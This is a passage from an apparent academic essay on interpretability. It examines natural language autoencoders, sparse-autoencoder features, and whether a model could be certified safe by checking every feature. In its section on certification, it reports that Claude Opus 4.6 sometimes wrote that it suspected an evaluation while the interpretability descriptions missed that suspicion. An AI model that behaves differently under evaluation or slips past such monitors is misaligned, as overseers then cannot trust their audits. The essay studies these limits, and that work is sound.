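*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA first trained on deliberately false examples. It eventually captured 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible. Both usually identified the last word correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. This was a small model with little training data, whereas 64% of the claims about themes from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible.

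Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, say that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. "The Lone Star State" may identify a representation of Texas, but this does not show that the model used that representation to get from Dallas to Austin. Researchers showed that it did by replacing the representation with one of California and seeing the answer change.

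NLA descriptions can also guide such experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows that the activation affects the rhyme, but it does not verify the description's other claims.

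Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. They also found that longer training made descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks, even as reconstructions kept improving. So, as with SAEs, better reconstruction does not reliably mean better explanation.

### Whether descriptions avoid decomposition

These methods avoid several atomist assumptions. An NLA has no fixed list of features, does not need one direction for each meaning, and can state relations that a sum of features leaves out, such as who did what to whom. It may also treat a combination as a unit. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built activations with the kind of arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". The NLA's descriptions mostly named the result and rarely mentioned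 the subtracted word.

But the descriptions still consist of separate claims. To create the initial training examples, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to list the four or five "most important features" that a model would use to predict the next word. Researchers check the resulting descriptions by deleting or changing one claim at a time. The parts are now statements rather than directions, and their number and wording can vary with the context. They are closer to Russell's facts than to a list of names, though nobody has shown that the statements match separate parts of the network.

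The methods also hide a decomposition, because the describer is itself a large neural network. We cannot tell which part of an activation produced a particular claim in the description, or whether the describer added the claim by inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs do not reveal how representations combine across layers or what procedure a model follows. An NLA can therefore suggest what a network represents at one point, but explaining the behaviour still requires experiments on the network's parts. Its success does not show that the network is holistic, because a network with separable parts can also be summarised as a whole.

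### Certifying a model by checking every feature

The proposal to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one is the most demanding use of the part-by-part approach. It does not need all of atomism. The features need not be simple, since an inspector could recognise a dangerous feature that had parts. The list also need not be unique, because any complete list would do, so disagreement between SAEs is not fatal in itself. But the proposal does need the following claims:

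- Plurality: the model divides into features that an inspector can understand one at a time.
- Completeness: everything that could produce dangerous behaviour appears on the list.
- Fixed meaning: a feature that is harmless when the inspector checks it is harmless in every other context.
- Causal independence: harmless features do not produce harm in combination.

Plurality has the best support, since researchers can identify many features and predict some of their effects. Completeness is doubtful because SAEs leave out part of each activation, and because a model could pursue a goal without representing it. Smith gives the example of a bacterium, which behaves as though it aimed to reproduce but need not represent that aim. The evidence on steering vectors and truth directions shows that researchers need to test whether each direction has a fixed meaning.

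Causal independence is the least plausible requirement. An inspector has to know how features combine as well as which ones are active, as Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" shows. At one second each, checking the 34 million latents of the SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would take just over a year. Checking every pair at that rate would take about 18 million years, and larger combinations would remain. An inspector could check only the combinations that occur in practice, but the certificate would then cover only the situations in the sample.

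Whole-activation descriptions do not remove this difficulty. They can state how concepts combine, but they may also omit a danger that is present. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but the NLA descriptions of activations at nearby words did not mention the suspicion. Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Researchers can use these methods to find problems, but failing to find any does not show that a model has none.

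A narrower guarantee, limited to a specified behaviour and range of inputs, is more realistic. Researchers can look for a small circuit, check that it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and use it to predict failures, as Gao and colleagues did for brackets. They must study the connections as well as the parts.
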